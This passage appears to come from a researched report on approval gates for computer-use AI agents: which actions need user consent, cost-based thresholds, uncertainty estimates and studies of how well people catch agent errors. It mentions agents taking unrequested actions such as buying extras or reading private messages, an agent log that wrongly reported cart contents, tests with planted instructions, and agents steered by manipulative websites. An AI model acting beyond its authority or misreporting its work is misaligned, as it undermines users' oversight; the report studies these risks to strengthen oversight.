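Published accounts differ on which messages Duet asks about before sending. In the announcement that ETV Bharat quotes, Anthropic says it designed Duet to ask before it sends a message, and doesn't limit this to certain kinds of message. Help Net Security mentions only potentially sensitive messages. If the narrower version is right, Duet might send a routine reply without asking, even though an email with no private data can still commit the user to a meeting or a price.

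Refunds send money out of a business, as purchases do, but a rule requiring approval for payments may not clearly cover them. The Paypers' *Anthropic adds Stripe Link and MCP to Claude Duet* reports that users approve each purchase, and that a separate connection to the payment company Stripe lets Duet send invoices, change prices and issue refunds. The article groups refunds with back-office work and mentions approval only for purchases. Duet may well treat a refund as a payment and ask first, but a rule that named refunds would leave less doubt.

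All of these rules describe what agents should do, but OpenAI's guide gives no figures for how often its models ask when they should. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic has tested Duet on routine tasks, planted instructions and situations that encourage it to exceed its authority, but gives no results. A useful measurement would count both how often an agent asks when the rules require it and how often it asks when they don't, because an agent that asked before every click would score perfectly on the first count alone.

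### Hard cases

A user can reverse some actions without reversing their consequences. If an agent changes a folder's sharing setting to "anyone with the link", the user can make it private again with one click, but someone may already have copied the files. A guard that only checks whether the setting can be restored would allow the change. OpenAI avoids this problem by listing sharing settings separately, whether or not the user can change them back.

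Typing can expose information too, because some web pages send text to their servers before the user presses Submit. OpenAI counts typing private data into a form, or visiting a web address that contains the data, as sharing it. The agent should therefore ask before it types a phone number, since deleting the number afterwards doesn't undo the disclosure.

Other actions look harmless because of the text on the button. On the first four pages of an appointment form, "Next" may open another page, while on the fifth it submits the booking. Magentic-UI's developer labels can't distinguish between these clicks, so the model has to judge each one from the page. A summary of the user's answers or a line such as "By continuing you confirm your booking" would be a strong clue. If the page gives no clue, asking the user is safer, but doing so on every page would quickly become tiresome.

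OpenAI suggests grouping risky actions into one approval request if they are well defined and about to happen. For the appointment, one request could cover entering the user's phone number and submitting the booking. The request should state both actions, because a person who approves filling in a form hasn't necessarily approved sending it.

The harness also has to check every action in a batch. If a batch fills in two fields and then clicks "Next", a gate that checks only the first action would let the agent submit the form. The harness needs to stop before the risky action and take a new screenshot for the approval request.

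### Approving the exact transaction

If an agent asks its user to approve buying a £40 ticket, the price may rise to £60 before the user answers. Duet keeps working while its user is away, so the wait might last for hours. The software shouldn't treat approval of a £40 purchase as general permission to click "Pay".

One way to enforce this is to save the details that the person saw and compare them with the live page:

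```
show the person the seller, items, total and card
if the person approves:
    read the same details from the live page
    if any of them has changed: ask again
    otherwise: pay, and mark the approval as used
```

Marking the approval as used prevents an agent that loses its connection from paying twice. But the page can still change between the last reading and the click, as with replay's step checks. The payment system can guard against this by refusing any charge that doesn't match the approval.

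With OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, the agent has no card number to use until the user approves the purchase, so it couldn't pay by ignoring the approval step. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) explains that the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a fingerprint, Face ID or something similar. The payment network then issues a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. The article doesn't mention a spending limit on the token. Without one, a £60 charge could still go through after the user had approved £40.

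Duet appears to have such a limit. It pays with a virtual card from Link, Stripe's digital wallet. A blogger on a Taiwanese technology site, summarising Anthropic's safety page, says the card can be used only once, with one seller and for one amount (17802032796, 2026, *Claude Duet 的四道憑證防線，能搬回自家專案*). The blogger also says users can't turn off future requests for payments. This is a second-hand account, but the design it describes would block both the £60 charge and a second £40 charge.

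A strict spending limit can't ensure that the agent buys the right thing. A ticket for Wednesday may cost the same £40 from the same seller as the ticket for Tuesday. The software still has to compare the items on the live page with those on the approval card, and if the agent works through the screen, that comparison is only as accurate as its reading of the page.

Approval to send a message should cover a specific text and set of recipients, since adding one address can leak private information. When Anthropic's separate check blocks a Duet message because it contains sensitive information, Duet can remove that information and try again, but it has to submit the new version for approval.

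## How to set an approval threshold

Fixed lists work for the easy cases, such as scrolling or emptying an account. For the many actions in between, the software needs an approval threshold, the level of risk above which the agent stops and asks. A short calculation gives a starting point, although some of its inputs are hard to estimate.

### The cost rule

Let *p* be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, and *L* the loss if a wrong action goes through. Asking for approval causes a loss *c*, which is mostly the reviewer's time and the interruption. The reviewer catches a wrong action with probability *d*.

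If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, the user pays *c* and still loses *L* whenever the reviewer approves a wrong action. Asking is cheaper when

$$c + p(1-d)L < pL, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p \times d \times L > c$$

The agent should therefore ask when *p* exceeds *c*/(*dL*). Suppose a wrong action would lose $500, the reviewer catches 60% of wrong actions, and asking costs $1 (two minutes of someone's time at $30 an hour). The threshold is 1/(0.6 × 500), or 0.33%, so the agent should ask if it has more than a 1 in 300 chance of being wrong.

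If the reviewer catches only 20% of wrong actions, the threshold rises to 1%. The agent should ask a worse reviewer less often because each interruption is less likely to stop a mistake. Writing more detailed requests may be better than asking less often, since it should raise *d*, but reviewers' confidence isn't a reliable measure of that improvement. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface raised users' confidence most when they had accepted a wrong output.

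The threshold also depends heavily on the possible loss. With *d* = 0.6 and *c* = $1:

| Loss if the action is wrong | Ask if the chance of an error is above |
|---|---|
| $5 | 33% |
| $50 | 3.3% |
| $500 | 0.33% |
| $5,000 | 0.033% |

A single confidence cut-off can't work for all actions. An agent that asks for approval whenever it is less than 90% sure will ask too often when a mistake would cost $5 and far too rarely when it would cost $500.

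Reviewers also refuse actions that were right. If a reviewer refuses a right action with probability *f*, and each such refusal costs *F*, the agent should ask when

$$p\,d\,L > c + (1-p)fF, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{c+fF}{dL+fF}$$

If the reviewer refuses 5% of correct actions and each of those refusals costs $20, the threshold in the $500 example doubles to 0.66%. If each of those refusals instead means missing a $200 discount, the threshold rises to about 3.5%.

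### How many requests are worth making

When errors are rare, even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are wrong, and asks for approval whenever a detector flags an action. If the detector flags 80% of the wrong actions and 5% of the right ones, the agent asks for approval of 8 wrong actions and about 50 right ones.

A reviewer with *d* = 0.6 stops 4.8 of those 8 errors on average. Reviewing all 1,000 actions would stop 6 if the reviewer stayed equally careful, but someone who answers 1,000 requests is unlikely to read them as closely as someone who answers 58. Full review stops more errors only if *d* stays above 0.48.

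The table adds two more invented detectors, one lenient and one strict. It keeps *d* at 0.6, the loss per error at $500 and the cost per request at $1.

| When the agent asks | Requests | Errors stopped | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | $5,000 |
| Detector flags 50% of wrong and 1% of right actions | 15 | 3.0 | $3,515 |
| Detector flags 80% of wrong and 5% of right actions | 58 | 4.8 | $2,658 |
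| Detector flags 95% of wrong and 30% of right actions | 307 | 5.7 | $2,457 |
| Always | 1,000 | 6.0 | $3,000 |

Full review costs more than the 58-request policy, even with an equally careful reviewer. Its 942 extra requests stop 1.2 more errors, at about $785 per error stopped, but each error costs only $500. Under the cost rule, those 942 actions don't need approval either. The detector didn't flag them, and two are errors, so each has a 0.21% chance of being wrong, which is below the 0.33% threshold.

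The strict detector comes out best, but it would lose its advantage if the increase from 58 requests to 307 lowered *d* from 0.6 to 0.55. This is the basic trade-off between autonomy and oversight. An agent with more autonomy makes mistakes that nobody had a chance to stop, while each additional request leaves the reviewer less attention for the others.

Users also want different things from the trade-off. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of computer-use agents with blind users, found that participants wanted agents to involve them in tasks that were ambiguous, consequential or hard to verify. One said, "I do not want it making decisions on its own." A user who can't easily check the result may discover a mistake late, which raises *L*, and may also struggle to judge the request, which lowers *d*. Participants wanted explanations as well as confirmations, and explanations can raise *d*.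 They also wanted help with single steps, such as finding a hidden control, without giving the agent the whole task.

### Where the chance of an error comes from

The software has to estimate *p* before it can check whether the action is right. It can prompt the model to rate its confidence, sample several answers and compare them for agreement, use a second model to evaluate the action, or look up how often similar actions have succeeded.

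A good estimate should rank wrong actions as riskier than right ones. It should also be calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the actions with *p* = 1% turn out to be wrong. An agent that gives every action a 1% chance of error may be perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help anyone choose which actions to review. A score that ranks actions well can still give inaccurate probabilities, which makes it unreliable for the cost rule.

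Researchers usually measure ranking by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong action gets a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) measured it for single clicks on four benchmarks. Each test gives the model a screenshot and an instruction, and the click counts as right if it lands inside the target.

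| Model | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of agreement between samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.61–0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.48–0.70 | 0.51–0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64–0.97 | 0.56–0.78 |

Most of these scores are too low for an efficient gate. A detector that flags 80% of wrong actions and 5% of right ones has an AUROC of at least 0.875. A detector with an AUROC of 0.70 would have to flag 54% of right actions to catch 80% of wrong ones, under the usual assumption that scores for both groups are normally distributed with equal spread. The agent in the example would then make about 540 approval requests instead of 58.

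Gemini's 0.97 also may not carry over to subtle mistakes. It comes from a benchmark on which Gemini hit only 45% of the targets, while four much smaller or older open models hit 88% or more. Gemini's stated confidence there was nearly always 0 or 1, and many of its failures may have been unusually obvious.

With open models, developers can also use methods that examine the numbers inside the network. The best of these methods reached 0.76 to 0.89, depending on the model and benchmark, and they were the most consistent family. Commercial models don't expose these numbers. Developers also can't assume that the best method on an open model will be the best on a commercial one. When Kumar and colleagues ranked the eight methods that work on both, the rankings for open and commercial models had an average correlation of only 0.08.

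A click on the far side of the screen is more likely to hit an unrelated control than a near miss is, so the methods were also tested on whether they could tell the two apart. The method that best detected errors was also best at ranking their severity in only 2 of 16 combinations of open model and benchmark. An agent might therefore need one score for *p* and another for *L*.

### Agreement, critics and track records

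For clicks, agreement means that repeated attempts land in the same place. Wang, Fan and Wang (2026), in *SafeGround*, run the model ten times on the same screen with some randomness and group the clicks into regions. If *q<sub>i</sub>* is each region's share of the total score, starting with the largest, and there are *M* regions, the doubt score for two or more regions is essentially

$$U = 0.6\Big(1-\sum_i q_i^2\Big) + 0.2\,\frac{-\sum_i q_i\log q_i}{\log M} + 0.2\,\frac{q_2}{q_1}$$

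The first two terms grow as the clicks spread out, and the third grows as the share of the second most common target approaches that of the most common. If the plus sign in the contacts app gets a share of 0.9 and a menu icon gets 0.1, the score is 0.22. If each gets 0.5, the score is 0.70.

This score had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.82 across six models, and it beat word probabilities on all four models that gave usable ones. Word probabilities suit clicks poorly because a model writes coordinates digit by digit. A wrong first digit in 1180 moves the click by 1,000 pixels or more, while a wrong last digit moves it by at most 9. *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (2026) proposes a measure that takes each digit's place into account.

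Agreement between samples can't be used to detect a mistake that all of them share. An agent that has misread Tuesday as Wednesday may click the wrong train in all ten samples. Sampling also multiplies the model calls for every click, including the many that nobody needs to check.

A second model may detect errors that the first one missed. *OS-Kairos* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o as a critic to score each action of a smaller phone agent from 1 to 5, then trained the agent to produce such a score with every action. The trained agent decided correctly whether to ask a human on 87% of steps when GPT-4o was the critic, compared with 58% when Qwen-VL-Max was.

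When a recording has run many times, its failure probability *p* can be estimated from those runs instead of from the agent's stated confidence. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that stated confidence can mislead users, and suggests testing whether measured reliability gives them a more accurate sense of when to trust an agent. But justifying a low *p* takes many runs. SkillDroid's 79 replays without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate 12 times the 0.33% threshold.

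### Reject rules and conformal prediction

The cost rule generalizes a well-known rule from the 1950s, when C. K. Chow studied machines that read printed characters and could refuse to read an unclear one. Chow's reject rule is to refuse when the chance of an error exceeds the cost of refusing divided by the cost of an error. Here that is *p* > *c*/*L*, the cost rule with a reviewer who never misses anything. When the software's estimate of *p* is exact, no other rule with the same number of refusals leads to fewer errors.

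Real software has only a doubt score, so it must learn from examples how often clicks with a given score are wrong. Wang and colleagues set aside clicks with known targets and use them to choose a cut-off score. The user sets α, the largest acceptable share of wrong clicks among those the agent accepts. The software then picks the highest cut-off for which a 95% upper bound on that share is no higher than α. The agent carries out clicks that score below the cut-off and passes the others to a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro.

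On ScreenSpot-Pro, a difficult benchmark of professional software, the average error rate among accepted clicks stayed below the chosen limit for every model. Combining Holo1.5-7B, a small model, with Gemini gave 58.7% accuracy, compared with 52.4% for Holo alone and 53.3% for Gemini alone. But these results used α = 0.34, the strictest level in the main comparison, which allows about a third of accepted clicks to be wrong. GTA1-7B couldn't meet any limit below 0.46. The doubt score restricts how strict a guarantee can be, and these models are far from meeting the 0.33% limit that a $500 mistake would require.

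The 95% figure may also be slightly too high, because this kind of bound applies to a cut-off chosen in advance. The software instead tries many cut-offs on the same data and keeps the most permissive one that passes.

Conformal prediction is a related method that gives a range of answers instead of a yes or no. Suppose a developer knows how far each of 99 past clicks landed from the centre of its target. For 90% coverage, the software takes the 90th smallest distance and draws a circle with that radius around the next click. The circle has at least a 90% chance of containing the centre of that click's target. An agent could ask for approval whenever the circle also includes a dangerous button.

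Kumar and colleagues tested such circles at 90% coverage. On the easiest benchmark, the open models needed a radius of 132 to 269 pixels. On ScreenSpot-Pro they needed 833 to 1,547 pixels, and even the smallest circle covers more area than a 1920×1080 screen. An agent that asked for approval whenever the circle contained something dangerous would ask almost all the time.

The conformal guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or its confidence scores are unreliable, but it requires exchangeability, which roughly means that the new click comes from the same population as the calibration clicks. Software changes break this assumption. After a redesign, the agent may miss by distances that never appeared in the calibration data. Model updates can have the same effect, and so can the approval gate, because the reviewer's corrections lead the agent to screens it wouldn't otherwise have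 reached. Even without a redesign, coverage for Gemini on ScreenSpot-Pro was a little low, at 88.4% instead of 90% and 92.6% instead of 95%. Kumar and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the calibration and test clicks.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to average coverage across all clicks. If one click in 20 confirms a payment, coverage could be 92% for other clicks and 50% for payments and still average about 90%. Calibrating payments separately would fix this, but it requires many payment clicks with known right answers.

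### Agents that learn when to ask

Better estimates matter only if the agent acts on them. Cheng and colleagues' trained agent, OS-Kairos, asks for help whenever its own score for a step falls below 4 out of 5. They tried it on 50 tasks on real phones:

| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Original small agent, never asking | 26% |
| GPT-4o alone | 36% |
| OS-Kairos, with GPT-4o answering its requests | 32% |
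| OS-Kairos, with a person answering its requests | 70% |

The gain was large only when the helper was human. GPT-4o could finish just 36% of the tasks alone, so it could hardly help an agent stuck on the difficult steps. The person also told the agent what to do, whereas a reviewer only approves or refuses an action.

On the researchers' own recorded dataset, OS-Kairos completed 88.2% of tasks, compared with 14.3% for the original agent. The OS-Kairos result is inflated because the evaluation supplied the recorded correct answer each time the agent asked for help, as a perfect reviewer would. Further training without any requests for help raised the original agent to 55.9%, so the gain from asking is much smaller than the difference between the first two figures.

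More than 70% of OS-Kairos's requests were warranted, compared with one in seven in the example of 1,000 actions. The difference may be due less to the quality of the detector than to how often the agent was wrong. The original agent got about 39% of steps wrong on this dataset. At that error rate, 91% of the requests from the example's detector would be warranted. As agents improve and make fewer errors, a larger share of the same detector's requests will be false alarms.

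About 3.6% of the steps that OS-Kairos carried out without asking needed help. That might be acceptable for opening menus, but it is more than ten times the threshold for a $500 mistake. This rate may not be exact, because an appendix to the paper contradicts the main text on how the underlying counts are defined.

In *InquireMobile*, Ai, Bu and colleagues (2025) trained a small phone agent to recognize when to ask a person, rather than scoring how likely each action was to be wrong. They used 975 screenshots of situations where annotators thought a person should step in, such as logins, payments, deletions and unclear requests. They tested the agent on 190 instructions designed to create such situations. It asked the right question at the right time in 52.6% of cases, compared with 5.8% for the best comparable model.

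The agent, a three-billion-parameter model from 2025, completed only 7.9% of the tasks, often because it clicked the wrong thing or opened the wrong app. It had little skill at doing the tasks, which is a separate skill from knowing when to ask. Current agents are far better at tasks, so its completion rate is a poor guide to theirs.

The agent was trained in two stages, and leaving out the second showed that users dislike false alarms. After the first stage alone, the agent often asked for confirmation when the user wanted it to carry on. About 200 people recruited in stations, schools and shopping malls rated this version 1.45 out of 5 and called its repeated requests redundant. The fully trained version scored 2.25, which was the highest in the comparison but still poor.

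Neither agent applies the full cost rule. OS-Kairos uses the same cut-off for every action, regardless of the possible loss. InquireMobile learned which situations annotators considered risky, but its training reward is the same for asking about a pop-up as for asking about a payment.

### Losses, rare errors and linked mistakes

Some losses are hard to price. Sending a private photograph to the wrong person may cost no money and still matter more than a $500 mistake. Instead of naming a price, the user could say how many approval requests they would answer to prevent one such mistake. If the answer is *N*, the agent should ask when *p* exceeds 1/(*dN*). A rough estimate is often enough. If the loss is between $50 and $5,000, the threshold is between 3.3% and 0.033%, so the agent should ask about an action with a 10% chance of error and needn't ask about one with a 0.01% chance. A more precise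 estimate would matter only for actions whose chance of error falls between those two thresholds.

Rare, severe errors are a more serious difficulty because so little data exists on them. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 0.33%, a developer needs about 900 trials in a row without an error. Suppose a mistake would cost $1 million and asking for approval costs $1. Asking saves an expected $6 if the chance of the mistake is one in 100,000, but only 60 cents if it is one in a million, which is less than asking costs. Showing that the rate is no higher than even one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 error-free trials, and the software would probably change before they were finished.

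Errors within a run also tend to share a cause. Suppose a run contains five wrong actions and the detector flags each with a probability of 80%. If the detections are independent, it will almost certainly flag at least one. If all five errors follow from the same misread date, the detector may flag all of them or none, and the chance of catching the problem stays near 80%. Cheng and colleagues' model of why agents fail also assumes independence, because it multiplies the success rates of separate steps. Shared causes make calibration less reliable too, because 1,000 clicks from 20 runs contain less information than 1,000 clicks from 1,000 separate runs.

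Asking for approval can also be more valuable when errors are linked. If one early question about the date would prevent five later mistakes, the *L* in the cost rule should include all five, because an agent that evaluates each click separately will ask too late.

### Combining a threshold with fixed rules

One reply to these objections is to take the most dangerous actions out of the calculation. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a gate that blocks forbidden actions first, then allows low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a person. They classify actions by whether the user can undo them and by how much damage they could do. This is a design proposal and comes with no measured error rates. A threshold can reduce the number of requests in the remaining group, while irreversible actions always go to the person:

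```
if the action is forbidden: refuse it
else if it is irreversible and could do serious harm: ask
else if it is on the list of safe actions: go ahead
else: estimate p and L, and ask if p × d × L is greater than c
```

The second line doesn't depend on *p*, so an agent that is confident but wrong still has to ask before it pays. For a $40 purchase with a 0.5% chance of error, asking costs $1 and saves an expected 12 cents. The other 88 cents in effect pays for protection against a bad estimate. If the agent has misread the date and the true chance of error is 5%, the same request saves an expected $1.20.

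Fixed rules for single actions can miss harm that builds up over many actions. If deleting one old contact loses the user $1 at most, the agent will never ask, because a $1 request to a reviewer who catches 60% of errors would save at most $0.60. But an agent that has misunderstood which contacts are old might delete 500. The software should apply the rule to the whole batch before the first deletion. If there is a 5% chance that the agent has misunderstood, one request saves an expected $15 (5% × 60% × $500).

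## How well people catch an agent's errors

The examples of the cost rule assumed a reviewer who catches 60% of wrong actions. In experiments, people have caught from 14% to 65% of errors, depending on what they were checking, how the software presented it and how many requests they had already answered. Most of these experiments had people judge finished answers, program code or scripted actions, and few had them approve a graphical agent's clicks as it worked.

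### Checking a web agent's answers

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of Magentic-UI by Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. To see how people check an agent in practice, the researchers had participants run three tasks at once: put a pizza in a shopping cart, list a website's tuna appetizers, and work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. (Mozannar and colleagues also describe the pizza task, so the two papers probably share these participants.)

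Participants working with the agent got the pizza order wrong in one of nine completed attempts, the recipe list in five of ten, and the aquarium sum in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items in the cart. The participant believed the log, although the browser showed only two.

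The next study measured detection more directly. Participants saw a question and the agent's finished answer, then judged whether the answer was right. They did this with three different displays, judging two wrong answers and one right one on each.

| Display | What it contained | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps in order | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
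| Citation | A short explanation linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each display had different tasks, so the specification may have done best because the errors in its tasks were easier to find. The participants' explanations are more informative than that result. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can encourage this mistake, because "look up the ticket price" is a sensible step even if the agent read the wrong price.

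Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the agent's full record and compared this new display with Magentic-UI's ordinary one in a controlled study. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with each display, and half the answers were wrong. They had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely. They judged correctly 73% of the time with the ordinary display and 77% with the new one.

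The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The new display did slightly better only because people accepted all the right answers with it, but rejected two with the ordinary display. People who found an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display, down from 271. But the new display also made people more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, raising their average confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. The researchers had built the checklist by hand from the agent's account of its work, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green tick.

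A detection rate of 13 in 24, or 54%, is close to the 60% in the worked examples. But it is based on only 48 judgements of wrong answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 67%. The conditions were also unusually favourable. Participants knew they were looking for errors, spent almost four minutes on each answer, and could redo the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't go to that trouble in everyday life.

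### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

A dark pattern is an interface design, such as a pre-ticked consent box, that tricks or pushes people into a choice. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with a different dark pattern, and recruited 22 people. Each person did eight tasks alone and oversaw Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, on the other eight. The researchers used recordings of Operator to keep its behaviour constant. Participants let the video play to approve the agent's actions and skipped it if they disagreed.

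Averaged over the 16 patterns, participants avoided 72% of the tricks when they worked alone and 85% when they oversaw the agent. The rate rose for ten patterns, stayed the same for four and fell for two. (The paper's text claims an improvement in 14 of 16, which appears to include the ties.)

The agent was responsible for part of this result. In an earlier test without a person, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 patterns. If the recordings were similar, a participant who let them play would have avoided those 11 as well. On the other five websites, Operator stopped to ask for confirmation, so the outcome depended much more on the person.

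| Dark pattern | What the website does | Avoided alone | Avoided while overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad default | Selects a harmful setting in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Trick question | Words a consent option confusingly | 45% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure | Presses the user for personal information | 25% | 50% |
| Forced registration | Makes an optional account look compulsory | 40% | 25% |
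| Hidden information | Disguises something relevant to the decision | 20% | 33% |

The average for these five rises from 33% to 54%, so an agent that stops and asks seems to help. But each percentage comes from only about 11 people, and the drop for forced registration could easily be due to chance.

Participants often ended the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. The study counted ending the task as avoiding the trick. Because every website contained a trick, the study can't measure how often participants would end a harmless task for the same reason.

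Overseeing the agent also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the live page, and 13 had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

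Tang and colleagues observed that participants nearly always examined an action when the agent asked for confirmation, but otherwise tended to let the agent continue. This somewhat supports approval gates over passive watching, at least for someone who oversees only eight tasks in an hour.

### Defects that pass the first check

A larger experiment used programming tasks, where researchers can plant a defect and determine exactly whether someone has fixed it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two it had a visible failure, which made the supplied checks fail. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning that the code passed those checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers warned participants in the instructions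 that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

The researchers traced how far each person's checking got:

| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
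|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without checking for a specific risk. The largest drop-off is between doing some checking and checking for a relevant risk. For example, one function added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example couldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

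A careful reviewer at an approval gate could likewise confirm the price, the seller and the card, and still miss a wrong date. But 39% isn't a good estimate for clicks and payments. A wrong date on a clear approval request is easier to see than a missing line of code, but a reviewer can't test a payment by running it several times. Even within the experiment, detection ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

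Skill at the task mattered more than experience with agents. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. People who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did. The beginner group had only six people and the advanced group only seven. If the pattern holds elsewhere, an accountant would review an agent's expense claims better than someone who merely uses agents every day.

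### Approving everything, some things or rules

None of these experiments compares different approval policies. The closest controlled comparison is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), which uses a scripted assistant that works through tools, not a computer-use agent. The 113 participants had no professional software background and supervised 18 actions over a simulated day. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

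| Who decides when to ask | Participants | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the assistant asks every time | 34 | 18 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| A model | 44 | 10 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| The user, through four rules set in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

The model sent all seven unrequested actions to the user for approval, along with three necessary ones. People therefore had fewer requests to answer than those who had to approve everything, and most of those requests deserved a refusal. They also spent longer on each one, about 12 seconds instead of 8. Yet they blocked no more of the unrequested actions. The six-point difference between the two groups is too small to interpret, but there is no sign that fewer requests made people better reviewers. The people who had to approve everything answered eighteen requests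 in under two and a half minutes, which may be too few to tire anyone.

The rules did worse. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group asked every time and 46% in the group where a model chose when to ask. Part of this gap is a selection effect, because participants who had chosen "never" didn't see those requests. Selection can't explain the whole gap, because the rules also blocked fewer unrequested actions in total. Yan can't determine the cause because the designs differed in several ways.

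However, people sometimes want an action they didn't request. Of the 34 people who reviewed everything, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. The blocking rates therefore depend both on how carefully participants read and on whether they agreed with Yan about what the assistant should do. The money and messages in the study were also imaginary.

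### What a high approval rate can mean

Data from real use comes mostly from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, quotes an earlier Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of permission requests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts safe actions from dangerous ones) reviews the agent's actions in place of the user.

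Such rates sound careless, but most requests may deserve approval. If *p* is the share of requests that are wrong, *d* the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of right requests that the reviewer refuses, then

$$\text{approval rate} = 1 - pd - (1-p)f$$

Three very different reviewers could all approve 97% of requests:

| Reviewer | Wrong requests | Share of wrong requests refused | Share of right requests refused |
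|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 3% | 100% | 0% |
| Inattentive | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Refuses at random | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The rise from 93% to 97% is equally hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, or Claude may have proposed fewer bad commands. The mix of users may also have changed, for instance if the people who disliked the requests had already switched them off. Anthropic says that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

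Measuring reviewers' attention requires giving them requests known to be wrong. Anthropic ran such a test, and the software site Hyrax gives the details. The reviewers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). A good classifier must also allow safe commands, since one that blocked every command would score 100% on this test. Anthropic used the results to justify making its classifier the default, so an independent test would be valuable.

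The 13.6% may partly reflect how hard the requests were to read. Hightower (2026), who repeats the figures, describes a request to approve eight lines of commands that look like random characters. A request to pay £40 for a train ticket is much easier to understand, so people might do better with a computer-use agent that writes clear requests.

People seem to treat plans differently from individual requests. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, and infers that developers read plans carefully but approve individual requests by reflex. That may be true, but developers can also reject a sound plan because they would prefer another approach, whereas they rarely have a reason to refuse a command that lists the files in a folder.

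### Approval fatigue and over-reliance

People can miss an agent's errors because of approval fatigue or over-reliance. Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve with less scrutiny as the number of requests grows. Over-reliance is accepting the agent's work without enough evidence that it is right, and it can happen on the first request.

Anthropic's test provides the most direct evidence of fatigue. Hyrax reports that people in the test blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's block rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands weren't harder to recognise in general, though they could still have been harder for people. The testers who reached 50 requests may also have been less careful from the start.

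Participants relied too much on the agent in several of the experiments. One participant in the aquarium task noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, trust seemed to return quickly after a failure. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had just six people, so this is only a hint about how fast caution fades.

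In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of software practitioners said they reviewed an agent's changes step by step, and 70.1% said they paid more attention to important or risky work. Interviewees tended to supervise the agent less as they grew more confident in it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

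Checking less when less is at stake is sensible and consistent with the cost rule, but it is dangerous when people rely on weak evidence instead. Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct, even though code can pass its tests and still contain errors, known as silent defects.

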